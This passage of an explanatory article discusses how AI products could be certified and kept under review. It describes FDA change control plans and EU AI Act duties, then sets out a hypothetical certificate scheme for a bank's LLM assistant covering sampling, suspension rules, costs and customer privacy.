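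### Who controls the version

A certificate becomes unreliable when the product changes, but retesting everything after each small correction would discourage companies from making them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a partial answer for medical devices that contain AI. Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans" in late 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

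A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the expected changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and their risks and benefits. Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes in brain scans and expects to retrain it for new scanners. The plan might require the retrained version to find at least 90% of strokes on a separate set of scans. If it does, the company can release the update without applying again. A change outside the plan, such as detecting tumours too, would generally need a new application.

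After approval, the manufacturer must also investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries linked to the device. Like all complaints, these reports are limited because someone must first suspect the software. The plans are too new for there to be much evidence on whether devices updated under them stay as safe as devices the FDA reviews again.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to changes. The supplier of a high-risk system must have it reassessed after a "substantial modification", but a change that the supplier specified at the first assessment doesn't count as one. The supplier must also collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, some of it from the firms that use the system. It must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. An outside body that issues a certificate must suspend or withdraw it if the system stops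 meeting the requirements and the supplier doesn't correct the problem.

There is no evidence yet that bank-style validation can serve a certifier, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They will apply from December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. An assistant that only explains fees would probably not count as high-risk. Certificates can last four or five years, which is far too long for a product whose vendor may replace the LLM several times a year. Suppliers of most high-risk systems that aren't part of another regulated product will assess their own systems, so often there will be no certifier.

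Both schemes assume that the company responsible for the product controls its software. A bank that rents an LLM doesn't, but it can pay for a dated snapshot of the model, use its contract to require notice of changes, and run a nightly test. If it needs more certainty, it can run an open-weight model on its own servers, though it would have to maintain the model itself.

### A certificate for the bank's assistant

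The design below is an illustration. Nobody has tried it, and the numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the parts fit together.

The certificate covers one installation at one bank. It specifies the dated LLM version, the prompt, the filter and the document collection. It limits use to questions in English about fees, deadlines and rules for personal accounts. Questions about joint accounts, investments and suspicious payment requests go to staff. The certificate expires after twelve months, or earlier if the vendor retires that LLM version.

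Before launch, the certifier asks the assistant 1,000 private questions, plus 150 on dispute deadlines. It asks each question three times through the live app, each time in a new conversation. Suppose 4% of the answers to the 1,000 questions are wrong, and the certifier accepts that error rate. What happens after a change depends on the kind of change.

| Change | Example | What the bank and certifier do |
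|---|---|---|
| Planned | A new overdraft fee | The bank runs questions generated from the new fee schedule and sends the certifier the results |
| Material | A new LLM, prompt or filter | The certifier runs the private test on the old and new versions before release |
| New use | Refunding fees | The bank applies for a new certificate |
| Unexplained | An odd result in the nightly test | The certifier runs the private test within five days |

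Each month the certifier also picks 500 conversations at random, and its reviewers grade them. If they find 30 or more wrong answers, they grade another 500. If the second sample also reaches 30, the certifier suspends the certificate. An assistant whose error rate is still 4% would fail both samples about once in 2,500 months. One that had worsened to 8% would fail both about 93% of the time. A rise to 6% would lead to suspension in only about 28% of months, so a moderate decline could last several months before the certifier suspends the certificate.

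The total can hide a weak topic, so reviewers also sort the sample by topic and investigate any topic with four or more errors. If the filter misses questions about the payment scam, which make up 5% of conversations, and the assistant gets a fifth of them wrong, reviewers would catch the problem in about three months out of four. With 20 topics of equal size, this rule would also cause at least one false alarm in more than a quarter of months, which is tolerable if a false alarm takes only a few hours of reading.

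Some failures are dangerous enough that a single case requires action. If the assistant tells a customer that a scammer's request is genuine, the bank has to report it to the certifier within three days and send all such questions to staff until it has fixed the fault. It then searches its logs for similar answers and contacts the customers who received them. Customers can complain to the bank as usual, but they can also complain directly to the certifier through a form on the certificate page in the app. Without the form, the certifier would hear only about complaints that the bank chose to pass on.

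When the certifier suspends a certificate, the bank must remove the badge the same day, and the certifier records the reason in a public register. If the problem is limited to one topic, the certifier can narrow the limits of use instead. This is probably the better first step in most cases, because a bank that expects to lose its certificate over one weak topic has more reason to dispute the errors than to fix them.

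The bank would pay a fixed annual fee into a pool, whose administrator would assign the certifier at random and pay it the same amount whatever it found. If each conversation takes four minutes to grade and reviewers cost $75 an hour, the monthly sample would cost about $2,500, or $30,000 a year, on top of the exams. That is a small expense for a bank with 100,000 conversations a month. A bank with 5,000 would need almost as large a sample for the same precision, so it would pay nearly 20 times as much per conversation. Small banks might have to accept quarterly reviews, which would detect failures more slowly. No organization currently exists to run such a pool for banks' chatbots.

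Reviewers read the conversations on the bank's system, which masks names and account numbers but keeps the type of account, since the right fee depends on it. They take away only grades, topics and short descriptions of errors. The vendor gets those descriptions but sees no conversation data beyond what it already processes to run the model. Masking helps but doesn't make the text anonymous. For example, a widow who mentions her late husband's dental practice in a small town may be easy to identify.

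The main US law on bank customers' privacy, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, generally requires a bank to give customers notice and a chance to opt out before it shares their personal information with an unaffiliated company. The law makes exceptions for auditors and for people who assess the bank's compliance with industry standards. A certifier might qualify, but it is unclear whether a new, private AI certificate counts as an industry standard. The bank could instead hire the certifier's reviewers as a service provider under a contract that limits what they do with the data. Under either arrangement, the certifier couldn't reuse customers' conversations for its own purposes, such as training an automated grader to sell to other banks. For customers in the EU, the bank would also need a legal basis for sharing the data and could share only what the review requires.

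These restrictions make it harder to turn real failures into better tests. If a reviewer finds a wrong answer about the scam, the certifier can't copy the customer's message into the test it gives other banks. An expert has to write a new question that is difficult in the same way but leaves out the customer's details, and might remove the vague wording that caused the wrong answer.
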